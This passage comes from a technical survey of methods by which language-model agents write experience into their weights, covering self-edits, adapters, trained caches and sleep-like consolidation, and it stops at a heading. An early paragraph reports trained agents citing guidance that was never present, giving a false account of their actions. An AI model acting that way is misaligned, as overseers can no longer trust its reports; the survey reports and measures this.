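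They trained a small classifier to find these sentences. It compares how probable each sentence is with and without the skill in context, and uses the model's internal representation of the sentence. Training then either ignores the flagged sentences or uses versions rewritten by a larger model. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, with all its weights trained and no skill loaded at test time. The first number is the percentage of tasks completed, and the second is the percentage of runs that cited missing guidance.

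| Training | Household tasks | Online shop | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 1.5 | 6.8 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Successful runs, skill kept in the training input | 76.3 / 1.8 | 35.4 / 1.4 | 5.3 / 0.0 |
| Successful runs, skill removed | 83.9 / 16.1 | 39.2 / 46.0 | 13.3 / 15.8 |
| Skill removed, flagged sentences ignored | 85.0 / 4.4 | 41.6 / 3.4 | 16.8 / 1.3 |
| Skill removed, flagged sentences rewritten | 85.4 / 1.8 | 37.4 / 13.2 | 9.8 / 1.3 |

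Ignoring the flagged sentences, which made up at most about 1.2% of the training tokens, removed most of the false references and left success about the same. Ignoring a similar share of randomly chosen sentences had no such effect. The method worked less well on the puzzles with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, where 10.3% of runs still cited missing guidance. Rewriting only the sentences the classifier flagged cost $165, plus a one-off $464 to label data for the classifier, compared with $1,378 for having a large model check and correct 2,281 puzzle runs.

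The trained 4B model did better on the household tasks without the skill than the original model did with it (67.5%). But the skill may not have been essential, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that lead to good results, reached 92.0% on the same tasks without it, though training took 5.7 hours instead of 1.3. Training on the cleaned data first and then using reinforcement learning reached about 96%.

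Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the false references afterwards. In models trained on the uncorrected runs, false references still appeared at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate. This is expected, because the reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. Invented references are a problem for anyone overseeing the agent, because they give a false account of why it acted.

### A model that writes its own training data

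In the SEAL method from Zweiger and colleagues, the model whose weights change also writes the training data, and learns from experience to write it better. They call each piece of data a self-edit. For a passage of text, a self-edit is a list of statements that follow from it. The method goes through these steps:

1. A program shows the model a passage, and the model writes five self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, the program trains a temporary copy of the model on it, using a LoRA adapter.
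3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers against a key.
4. The program keeps the self-edit whose copy scored highest.
5. After 50 passages, the program fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning self-edits, so that it writes more like them in future.

Two rounds of this were enough. The program discards the temporary copies, along with the facts they learned about particular passages, but the original model learns to write better training data. The table shows the percentage of questions a model answered correctly without access to the passage, after training on one passage at a time and after training on 200 together.

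| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's statements after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A 7-billion-parameter model thus learned to write slightly better training data for itself than GPT-4.1 had written for it. But the human-written prompt mattered just as much. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4% before any reward training and 55.6% after two rounds.

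In a second experiment, the model also chose its own update settings. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, saw a few examples from a grid puzzle. It then decided how to create more examples by rotating or resizing the grids, how large each weight adjustment should be and how many training passes to make. After reward training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. This result comes from 40 attempts at eight puzzles, all selected because they were solvable with known, human-chosen settings.

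SEAL needs a lot of computation because each score requires a separate training run. One round took 750 runs and about six hours on two data-centre processors. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it has the passage in context. That would let the method run on unlabelled text such as an agent's logs, but it would remove the outside check on what the model learns.

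Forgetting was the other weakness. As the researchers applied self-edits for eight passages in turn, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran the same kind of test over 100 passages, and accuracy on the earlier ones fell to 1.3%. Before any updates, the model scored 28.2%, so the updates had erased knowledge it already had.

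### Work since SEAL

Wang and colleagues instead had the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choose up to ten of its 28 layers to update for each passage. It loses reward if an update damages what it learned earlier. Accuracy right after each update rose to 35.4%. Accuracy on earlier passages at the end was 20.5%, much better than 1.3% but still below the 28.2% of a model that had learned none of the passages. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1% at the end, so letting the model choose did little to prevent forgetting, though it helped the model learn new passages.

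*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lets a model write both its training data and the instructions for making that data, and choose some of the training settings. With Qwen3-8B and an archive of its best and worst earlier instructions, accuracy peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instructions written by people. The model's ideas also quickly became similar, and the archive could speed that up. Larger models may do better.

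Ren and colleagues applied the process within a single task. When an agent's context fills up, the software prompts it to write question-and-answer pairs about the session so far. The software then trains an adapter on those pairs, clears the context and lets the agent continue. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole run based on its final result, so the agent can learn to write pairs that help it later. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, this method did better than summaries or retrieved notes on tests of long conversations, multi-part web searches and learning from documents.

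Another response to forgetting is to add examples of old skills to the training data. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model to write questions and answers for four familiar types of task, then mixes these with the new examples. When Qwen3-4B was trained to classify opinions, its average accuracy on four other tasks, none of them rehearsed, fell by 4.3 percentage points without the added examples and rose by 1.1 points with them. It learned the new task equally well either way. In another experiment, the 4B model made useful choices about which old tasks to rehearse, but smaller models chose no better than chance.

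If the training set has a fixed size, reminders take the place of other examples. When 59 of 256 examples were reminders, the largest drop on other tasks shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on a set of medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5.

### Who makes each decision

Whether a system modifies itself depends partly on who makes these choices. The methods differ widely on this, though each ends with a training run that changes a model's behaviour.

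| Decision | Dennis and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zweiger and colleagues (SEAL) | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to train | Researchers, who propose a nightly schedule | Researchers | Researchers' script | Software, when the context is full |
| What to learn from | Claude Sonnet 4 | Task environment, by success or failure | Researchers choose the passages | The agent |
| Wording of the data | Claude Sonnet 4 | The agent, with flagged sentences ignored or rewritten | The model | The agent |
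| What to discard | A script removes duplicates | Task environment and a classifier | Scores on outside questions, during reward training only | The agent, following written instructions |
| Training settings | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers for passages, the model for puzzles | Researchers |

In Dennis and colleagues' pipeline, the model being trained makes no decisions about its training. Claude wrote the conversations, so they are not the model's own experience. In Ren and colleagues' system, the agent controls part of the process. It chooses what to learn and how to word it, and the software trains on the result without another check, but people wrote the request for question-and-answer pairs, set the trigger and fixed the training settings.

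### How a mistaken lesson gets through

Suppose the 50 MB rule is false, and the large file failed because the server's disk was nearly full that afternoon. The two 40 MB parts succeeded because an administrator had cleared some space just before the agent tried them. From these results, the agent wrote a reasonable but wrong note, which the checks in these pipelines would mostly accept.

| Check | What it catches | Result for the false rule |
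|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | The same fact listed twice under one name | Passes, and remains once |
| Requiring support in the log | Lessons that the model made up | Passes, because the agent stated the rule in the log |
| Task success | Lessons that make tasks fail | Passes, because split files still arrive |
| Detecting references to missing text | Remarks such as "according to the guide" | Passes, because the response cites nothing |
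| Questions written from the same log | Facts that training failed to store | Passes, and learning the rule raises the score |
| Questions from an independent source | Facts that contradict that source | Fails, if a question covers the limit |
| Uploading an 80 MB file whole | A limit that doesn't exist | Fails, because the upload works |

Success checks mainly catch errors that make a run fail. If the agent had recorded the limit as 500 MB instead of 50 MB, its uploads would fail and the filter would drop those runs. A needless precaution doesn't cause a failure, so the filter would keep runs that include it. Over time, an agent that trains on its successful runs could pick up many such habits, each slightly wasteful and hard to notice.

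Reading the log more times doesn't necessarily prevent errors. Dennis and colleagues keep every fact that any of Claude's three readings produced, so one misreading is enough to put an error into the training data. Keeping only facts that appeared in all three would remove many of those errors, but not mistakes already in the log, which all three readings would repeat. They acknowledge that errors from a day's conversations can end up in the weights, and they did not measure whether training changes the model's refusals or other safety behaviour.

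Testing the model after training catches different problems, but average accuracy, the usual summary, can hide them. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, an update changed 3.56% of the answers on four older tasks from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 points. A developer would have to compare individual answers before and after the update to see the losses.

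Only evidence from outside the log exposes the false rule. SEAL's questions came with an answer key that the model had not written, so a high score meant that the model had learned something true about the passage. An agent's logs rarely come with such a key, but many of its lessons are easy to test. The agent could upload one 80 MB file whole before anyone trains on the note, then repeat the test every few months in case the server changes. It can't run a test like this on a note that the user prefers short answers, so the user would have to confirm that note.

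## Where the memory is written: full weights, adapters and generated weights

Once the rehearsal data for the 50 MB rule exists, the developer has to decide which parameters to train. The main options, ordered from least to most change to the original model, are a trained cache that the model reads like context, a separate adapter for each memory, an adapter merged into the original weights, and an update to all the weights. Some designs store memories elsewhere, such as in fast weights that the model updates while it runs or in new channels in its layers.

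The choice of destination mostly affects the cost, the side effects on unrelated tasks, and how easily someone can take the rule out again.

### A trained cache

When a language model reads a text, it computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers, for every token at every layer. To write the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. The software saves these lists in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. The cache can take up a lot of memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports 84 GB for Llama 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens.

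Their alternative is to train a much smaller cache in advance. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the cache's keys and values until the model answers questions about a document roughly as it would with the whole document in context. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora (2025) call the trained cache a cartridge because software can swap it in and out like a game in an old console.

When a cartridge was trained to predict the document's own text, the model could recite a financial report almost perfectly from a cache 107 times smaller than usual, but it could do little else with it. The researchers therefore had the model generate short conversations with itself about one chunk of the document at a time. They then used context distillation with forward KL, where the teacher had the chunk in its context and the student had only the cartridge.

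Cartridges trained this way performed as well as putting the full document in context while using 38.6 times less memory, and they let a server with many users produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. On questions about patients' medical records, a 0.96 GB cartridge scored 55.1%, better than the model with the records in context, and a 52 MB cartridge scored 47.7%. The method also handled a 484,000-token grammar book with a model whose context window is 128,000 tokens. Two separately trained cartridges worked together on questions that needed the annual reports of two companies. Training one cartridge takes about 30 minutes on eight data-centre processors, which is reasonable for a codebase that a whole team queries all day but hardly worthwhile for one line about a file limit.

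Eyuboglu and colleagues also put the same documents into LoRA adapters. As the adapters grew to 1.06 GB, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. It fell only to 54.3% with cartridges of up to 0.96 GB. A plausible reason is that cached keys that match nothing in the question can have little effect on the model's output, whereas an adapter alters the calculation for every token.

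Researchers disagree on whether a cartridge counts as weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it as a small set of parameters, a kind of adapter. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) write in *Doc-to-LoRA* that a trained cache does not put the information into the model's weights. Both descriptions are fair, since training produces the cartridge's values but the model reads them as it reads context.

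### A separate adapter for each memory

Let *W* be one grid of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. With the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the model runs as if the grid were

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and *r* is the rank. At rank 8, *A* and *B* have 32,768 numbers each. Training therefore adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or one for every 256.

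For an input *x*, a list of 4,096 numbers, the software computes *Wx* + *BAx*. *A* reduces the input to eight numbers, and *B* expands those eight into 4,096 corrections to the output. Any entry of *W*′ can differ from *W*, but the whole correction is computed from those eight numbers. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Unloading the adapter later restores the original model exactly.

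An adapter can store only a limited amount. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". At every rank, accuracy fell once the list got long enough, and it fell sooner at lower ranks. But low-rank adapters stored more per trained parameter, which suggests using many small adapters instead of one big one. On a 64,000-token phone book, a single large adapter reached its capacity, while a set of small ones with the same total size stayed accurate. However, the researchers specified which small adapter held each answer, and an agent would have to work that out.

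### Adapters that a second network writes

Training an adapter for every new document is slow. Charakorn and colleagues instead built Doc-to-LoRA around a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It stores a document as follows:

1. The frozen model reads the document once, and the software records its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.
2. For each layer, the hypernetwork condenses the activations of all the tokens, however many there are, into eight lists of numbers.
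3. It turns each list into one row of *A* and one column of *B*, which makes a rank-8 adapter for one grid of weights in that layer.
4. If the document is longer than about 8,000 tokens, the software splits it into chunks, repeats the process for each one and stacks the results. Three chunks produce an adapter of rank 24.
5. The software attaches the adapter to the frozen model, which then answers questions without the document.

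No step compares the model's output with a target or adjusts anything in response, so there is no training run for that document. The training took place earlier, on the hypernetwork itself. Ordinary context distillation looks for the weights that bring student and teacher together for one document. Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork *H* to do this for documents in general, by minimising the average of

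KL(*P*(*x*, *c*; *W*) ‖ *P*(*x*; *W* + *H*(*c*)))

over many documents *c* and questions *x*. Here *P* stands for the model's next-token probabilities, given the input before the semicolon and the weights after it, and *H*(*c*) is the correction *BA* that the hypernetwork writes for the document. They used about 3.2 million documents. For Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, this took around five days on eight processors, and a different model would need a new hypernetwork.

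The table compares Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary distillation into a rank-8 adapter. Each score is given as a percentage of the model's score when the document, truncated if necessary, is in its context. The other figures are the time and processor memory needed to store one document.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 82.5%, under 1 s, under 2 GB | 68.9%, over 100 s, over 40 GB |
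| 2WikiMultihopQA (long) | 84.4%, 0.6 s, 3.8 GB | 74.5%, 465 s, 60 GB |
| MultiFieldQA (long) | 48.5%, 0.5 s, 3.7 GB | 52.8%, 431 s, 53 GB |
| QASPER (long) | 54.3%, 0.5 s, 4.8 GB | 48.0%, 410 s, 46 GB |

The speed gain is huge, but the adapter's score as a share of the in-context score overstates its contribution, because the model gets some answers right without the document. On SQuAD, the model's answers covered 18.5% of the reference wording without the passage, 74.0% with the adapter and 88.6% with the passage in context. The adapter therefore delivered about 79% of the improvement gained by putting the passage in context.

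Ordinary distillation also had only 20 to 25 practice questions per document. On a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, raising the number from 20 to 100 improved its score from 50.6% to 65.0%, but storing each passage then took over ten minutes. Doc-to-LoRA scored 86.6% on the same sample. Charakorn and colleagues expect that with hundreds or thousands of practice questions, ordinary distillation would probably score higher than Doc-to-LoRA.

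The adapters can also interfere with the model's existing knowledge. When the stored text was only the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model's score on unrelated SQuAD questions, asked without their passages, fell from 20.1% to 9.6%. With ordinary distillation of the same sentence, the score was 21.1%. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork treats every future question as being about the stored text, because its training data included only such questions.

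With a method this fast, a coding agent could turn the 50 MB lesson into an adapter mid-session. But without rehearsal data, no examples of the 30 MB report or the design team's server would limit the rule. How broadly the rule applied would depend on tendencies the hypernetwork learned from other documents.

### CLIK

In October 2026, a Tencent-led group introduced CLIK, which works on the same principle with a larger generator of about a billion weights. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, call the approach "parametric flow". Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's part of the adapter separately, whereas CLIK divides the whole adapter into equal pieces and repeatedly passes information between them, within and across layers, so that they fit together. Without this exchange, CLIK's SQuAD score fell from 46.3 to 32.6.

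For the comparison below, Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA on their own data and model, Qwen3-4B. Recall is the percentage of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 also penalises extra words. For the last column they made pairs of passages that differed in one invented fact, and checked whether the model gave the version it had stored.

| Method | SQuAD, F1 | SQuAD, recall | Invented fact correct |
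|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in context | 71.1 | 89.6 | 93.8% |
| CLIK | 46.3 | 81.7 | 72.5% |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 29.6 | 79.1 | 43.2% |

Answer length accounts for most of the apparent contradiction between the F1 of 29.6 and Charakorn and colleagues' result. The retrained model included nearly as many of the right words as CLIK, but its answers were longer. The invented facts are better evidence for CLIK, since the model could not have known them beforehand. When a passage contradicted common knowledge, CLIK followed the passage 56.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a model that had the passage in context. This weakness could matter for an agent whose server has unusual rules.

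CLIK took 427 milliseconds to store a 2,048-token document in an adapter, compared with 182 to read it into an ordinary cache, but the adapter took up 40.5 MiB, compared with 288 for the cache. Training the generator took 39,100 processor-hours. Most of the variation between documents was in one of the six thin matrices CLIK generates for each layer. A version that generates only that matrix and shares the other five between documents needs 2.8 MiB per document, but its average F1 over six tests was 26.4, down from 30.0 for the full version.

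An agent's notes keep growing, so Zhong and colleagues also tried generating each new adapter from the previous adapter and the latest exchange, without training the generator further. The SQuAD score dropped to 25.2, from 46.3 for a single question on a fresh adapter. Rebuilding the adapter from the full history worked, but the agent then has to keep that history as text.

### A bank of adapters

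A few months of daily work would leave the agent with hundreds of adapters, and something has to pick the right one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, trained one adapter for each of several hundred short documents, using 1,000 generated questions per document. When a request comes in, their system does three things:

- **Retrieve.** A search model compares the request with the documents and finds the three or five closest.
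- **Route.** The system switches on each of the corresponding adapters for a single token. A small trained network then picks one, based on the search score and the model's internal state.
- **Gate.** The system measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer, and falls back on the original model if the uncertainty is too high.

Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* over the probabilities *p* of all possible tokens, measures uncertainty. It is 0.33 nats for two options at 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 nats for an even split. A model with a document in its context usually has lower entropy at the first word of its answer when the question is about that document, and the adapters learn this pattern through distillation.

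The table compares the bank with methods that write every document into the same adapter, one after another. NarrativeQA is a set of questions about stories. The scores measure overlap with reference answers. The models are the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 0.5 billion weights.

| Where the information is | NarrativeQA, 7B | SQuAD, 7B | SQuAD, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.4 | 22.0 | 9.6 |
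| One adapter, best of three methods | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Bank, system chooses from three | 27.7 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Bank, right adapter given | 36.8 | 57.0 | 50.1 |
| Three retrieved documents in context | 46.6 | 72.2 | 42.6 |
| Right document in context | 55.0 | 85.4 | 57.7 |

The bank easily outperformed the models with a single adapter, but those models were a very weak baseline. They did worse than models with no information. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options that has nothing to do with the documents, they scored about 20%, which is no better than guessing. So these adapters had damaged the model as well as failing to retain the documents' content. With one of the methods, the smaller model scored 26.5 on a story right after learning it and 6.6 after learning one more.

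The results are much closer when separate adapters are compared with a single adapter trained on all the documents together. Back and colleagues made this comparison with 15 research papers. Separate adapters did better when the researchers selected the right one, but they could do worse than the shared adapter when a standard text search made the selection. The case for a bank of separate adapters therefore depends on how good the search is. It also depends on whether the memories arrive all at once or one by one, as an agent's do.

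Keeping an adapter always on lowered the larger model's CommonsenseQA score from 85.2% to 72.4%. Gating recovered about half of that loss, raising the score to 79.4%. But the gate checks only for confidence, so it would let through an adapter that holds a false 50 MB rule.

For the larger model, putting the retrieved text into the context worked far better than any version of the bank. With 4,000-token documents, the bank cut the computation for each request by a factor of about 400, because the model doesn't have to read the text. But the bank needs a lot of storage. At the rank Zheng and colleagues used, an adapter for the 7B model has about 160 million numbers and takes up more than 300 MB. Each adapter holds one SQuAD passage, and these passages average 159 tokens.

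### Merging an adapter, or changing every weight

A developer can also merge an adapter into the original weights by computing *W* + *BA* once and saving the result over *W*. Hu and colleagues recommend this for speed, since the model then skips the extra multiplication. The agent behaves the same as it would with a separate adapter, apart from rounding differences, because *Wx* + *BAx* equals (*W* + *BA*)*x*.

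Subtracting *BA* undoes the merge if someone has kept the adapter. Undoing a merge is harder if the developer merges a new adapter every night, because each later adapter was trained on a model that already included the earlier ones. Subtracting an old adapter then leaves a combination that nobody has tested.

Full fine-tuning uses no adapter and trains all 16,777,216 numbers in the example grid, along with those in every other grid. Hu and colleagues needed 1.2 TB of GPU memory to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this way and 350 GB with LoRA. A hundred fully trained versions would take about 35 TB of storage, compared with 354 GB for one original and a hundred adapters. Full fine-tuning therefore suits a single shared model, like Cursor's Composer, much better than a separate model for each user or project.

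Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke the trained grids down into their independent directions and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce very different structures. Equal scores on a new task are therefore poor evidence that the two methods changed the model in the same way. After a full update, nothing marks which of the changed numbers hold the 50 MB rule, so the developer can't remove the rule on its own and has to restore an earlier copy of the whole model.

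| Destination | Do the original weights change? | Is there a training run for this memory? | Can someone detach the memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cache | No | Yes, on the cache only | Yes, by unloading the cache |
| Separate adapter, trained | No | Yes, on the adapter only | Yes, by unloading the adapter |
| Separate adapter, generated | No | No, only an earlier one for the generator | Yes, by unloading the adapter |
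| Merged adapter | Yes | Yes, unless a generator wrote the adapter | Only by subtracting a saved adapter or restoring an earlier copy |
| All weights | Yes | Yes, on the whole model | No, only by restoring an earlier copy |

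## Sleep-like schedules that consolidate and then clear the context

A developer who has chosen where to write a memory still has to decide when to write it and what to do with the original text. Some researchers have designed schedules based on sleep. The model works normally for a while, then stops taking new input, moves recent material from short-term memory into a longer-lasting form, and clears the short-term memory before resuming work.

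Several products use the words "sleep" and "dreaming" for processes that only rewrite notes, so a system described in these terms does not necessarily change its weights.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

The idea goes back to complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. In this theory, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the large outer layer responsible for most perception and thought, learns slowly. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences in the neocortex, slightly changing the connections there each time. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

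Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from a patient known as HM, he could no longer form new memories of events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but kept older ones. In three experiments, animals remembered better when more time had passed between learning and the damage. If the hippocampus only held a second copy of each memory that faded with time, a longer delay wouldn't have improved recall, so something must have moved or changed in the meantime.

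There is also evidence of replay. Hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored a new place fired together again when it rested or slept afterwards, but they had not done so during sleep beforehand. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this activity reached the neocortex.

McClelland and colleagues use simulated neural networks to explain why the neocortex learns slowly. They trained one on facts about living things, such as that a robin can fly, going through the whole set 500 times and making small adjustments. Because facts about different animals alternated, the network learned what the animals had in common, which lets such a network apply what it knows about birds to a new bird. Training on one thing at a time can destroy earlier learning. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, a simulated network learned one task and then another,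 and its performance on the first fell to 52%, no better than chance. Mixing the two tasks prevented this, and so did periods of simulated sleep. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the neocortex can quickly absorb new memories that fit an existing pattern, so those memories may not need these precautions.

Neuroscientists disagree about what happens to the original memory, and *Mela* (Chen, 2026) compares three views. In the standard view, the memory moves to the neocortex and no longer needs the hippocampus. Multiple trace theory holds that memories of particular events always depend on the hippocampus. The transformation hypothesis holds that the memory changes, so the neocortex keeps the gist but the hippocampus is still needed for detail. For a coding agent, the standard view suggests deleting the log once training has stored the 50 MB rule. The other two suggest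 keeping it, since someone may later need to know which uploads failed and when.

Chen used the transformation hypothesis to design a language model with two memory modules. One updates often and is meant to hold detail, while the other updates less often and is meant to hold the gist. The model combines them for each prediction. It predicted text better than standard models at all three sizes tested, and kept working on texts much longer than the 4,000 tokens it had trained on. These results don't prove that the modules separate detail from gist as the hypothesis describes.

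The theory gives good reasons to have a fast store and a slow one, and to mix new material with old, but much less support for clearing the fast store right after one round of consolidation. In two of the animal experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance. These results don't prove that software needs a similar delay, because training can take far bigger steps than the neocortex does. But a developer who followed the theory would keep the fast store's contents through many rounds of consolidation.

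### Memory that updates at several speeds

An ordinary language model has one memory that changes with every token, its context, and one that never changes after training, its weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and Cornell University, describes a model with levels of memory in between. The model contains a chain of blocks that update at different frequencies. For example, one block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. A block's update frequency is defined as the number of times it updates while the slowest block updates once.

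Each update to a fast block can overwrite what it held, so the model first "sleeps" and copies that knowledge into the next, slower block. The process has four steps:

1. The software computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small group of weights, called a low-rank expert, to the slower block. The expert has the same two-thin-grids form as a LoRA adapter.
3. The model as it was before the update becomes the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert. Training adjusts only the expert, until the student responds much as the teacher does.
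4. The software applies the update to the fast block, erases the experts it gained in earlier sleeps, and switches on the new expert in the slower block.

With the intervals above, the fast block goes through this process ten times before the slower block's own update. Behrouz and colleagues call the transfer Knowledge Seeding because a smaller model teaches a larger one, the reverse of most distillation. Unlike in context distillation, the teacher and student start with different weights.

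A sleeping model receives little or no outside data, so it trains on text that the teacher and student generate. Training combines a distillation loss with a reward for imitation. The teacher writes a passage, the student continues it after seeing only the beginning, and the reward depends on how closely the student's continuation matches the teacher's in meaning and wording. The researchers added the reward because a student trained with distillation alone had stored the knowledge but used it poorly.

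In the neuroscience theory of consolidation, the neocortex protects old knowledge by relearning it alongside the new. Behrouz and colleagues instead freeze the old weights and reserve fresh ones for the new material. Because it is hard to add weights to a running model, they suggest creating spare ones in advance and switching them on as needed. A model with a fixed supply would presumably run out of spare weights after enough sleeps.

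### Results for consolidation alone

The most relevant test of memory used two languages the model had not seen in training, Manchu and Kalamang. The model studied one after the other, then had to translate both into English. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, the model translated each language nearly as well as when it had studied only that one. Trained caches and ordinary fine-tuning each did worse than context alone on at least one of the languages.

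On long documents, adding consolidation stages improved the model's answers. Updating the slowest block more often made them worse, which fits the idea that long-term memory should change rarely. The model also outperformed the comparison methods at learning new categories of text over time. On BABILong, a test of finding and combining facts in very long texts, it scored almost perfectly at lengths of up to 10 million tokens.

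The researchers also applied the method to competition mathematics, where they tested its parts separately. The table gives the average percentage of problems Qwen3-8B solved over 16 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Consolidation, complete | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
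| Consolidation without imitation reward | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| Consolidation without added weights | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

The added weights, which are central to the design, improved the scores by only 1.0 to 1.2 points. Each of these competitions has about 30 problems, so the gain is roughly a third of a problem. The mathematics scores also don't measure whether the model retains old memories, and the language test is better evidence for that.

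### Dreaming as practice

In the second phase of sleep, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes its own training data. The method extends SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing data that improves a temporary copy of it. Behrouz and colleagues add a step that selects which pieces of data, or "dreams", to test. This step scores each dream based on the weight changes that training on it would cause, then keeps the highest-scoring dreams and a few chosen at random.

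The sleep analogy inspired one new component. While the model writes a dream, each block with several experts also uses an expert picked at random. This is meant to bring in unrelated knowledge, as human dreams seem to.

Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as self-improvement without human supervision, but the reward still requires a test of whether the copy improved. In the experiment on learning facts, the test was a set of questions with known answers, as in SEAL. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

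| Version | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Consolidation and dreaming | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Same, without random experts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Same, without selection by weight change | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Same, without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the gain. Removing it eliminates 13.2 of the 17.0 points gained on single passages and 10.0 of the 14.3 gained on 200 passages. But SEAL already provides most of this benefit, and the full design adds only two or three points. The random experts contribute 0.9 and 1.5 points. By comparison, Zweiger and colleagues raised SEAL's score to 55.6% with a better prompt.

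On eight grid puzzles chosen the same way as SEAL's, the full design succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. If this test also used 40 attempts, the difference is three attempts.

The 200 passages went into a single training run, so this experiment doesn't show what happens over 200 nights of separate sleeps.

### Writing the context into fast weights

The other main sleep design, from *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), updates fast weights during sleep instead of training the model. Fast weights are a grid of numbers that the model rewrites as it reads.

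A KV cache grows by a key and a value with every token. A fast-weight layer instead adds each pair to one grid *S* of fixed size. A simple version of the rule is

*S*(new) = α*S*(old) + β*vk*ᵀ,

where *k* is the key, *v* is the value, and *vk*ᵀ is a grid of each number in *v* multiplied by each number in *k*. The model computes α and β from the current token. They lie between 0 and 1, and set how much of the old grid to keep and how strongly to write the new pair. To read from the memory, the model multiplies the grid by a query.

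In a small example where α and β are 1 and the grid starts empty, storing the value (5, 2) under the key (1, 0) gives a grid with rows (5, 0) and (2, 0). Storing (3, 7) under (0, 1) changes the rows to (5, 3) and (2, 7). Multiplying this grid by the query (1, 0) returns (5, 2), the first value. But any third key would overlap with at least one of the others, and its value would mix with theirs. Fast weights therefore save space but lose detail as they fill up.

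Many recent models combine fast-weight layers with ordinary attention, which reads the KV cache. Lee and colleagues add a sleep each time the context window fills up:

1. The model stops taking new tokens.
2. It processes the contents of the window *N* times. Each pass starts from the results of the previous one and updates the fast weights.
3. The software clears the KV cache and keeps the fast weights.
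4. The model reads the next window. When it has to answer, it makes one ordinary pass with no extra thinking time.

With *N* = 1, this is the same as an ordinary combined model. The slow weights, which determine how the model writes to the grid, stay fixed during sleep. Earlier training adjusted them to make answers after sleep more accurate. In the experiments, the fast weights started at zero for each new problem, so the method carried information between windows but not between tasks. For an agent to remember the 50 MB rule the next day, its software would have to save the grid and reload it, which these experiments did not test.

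### More passes help with harder reasoning

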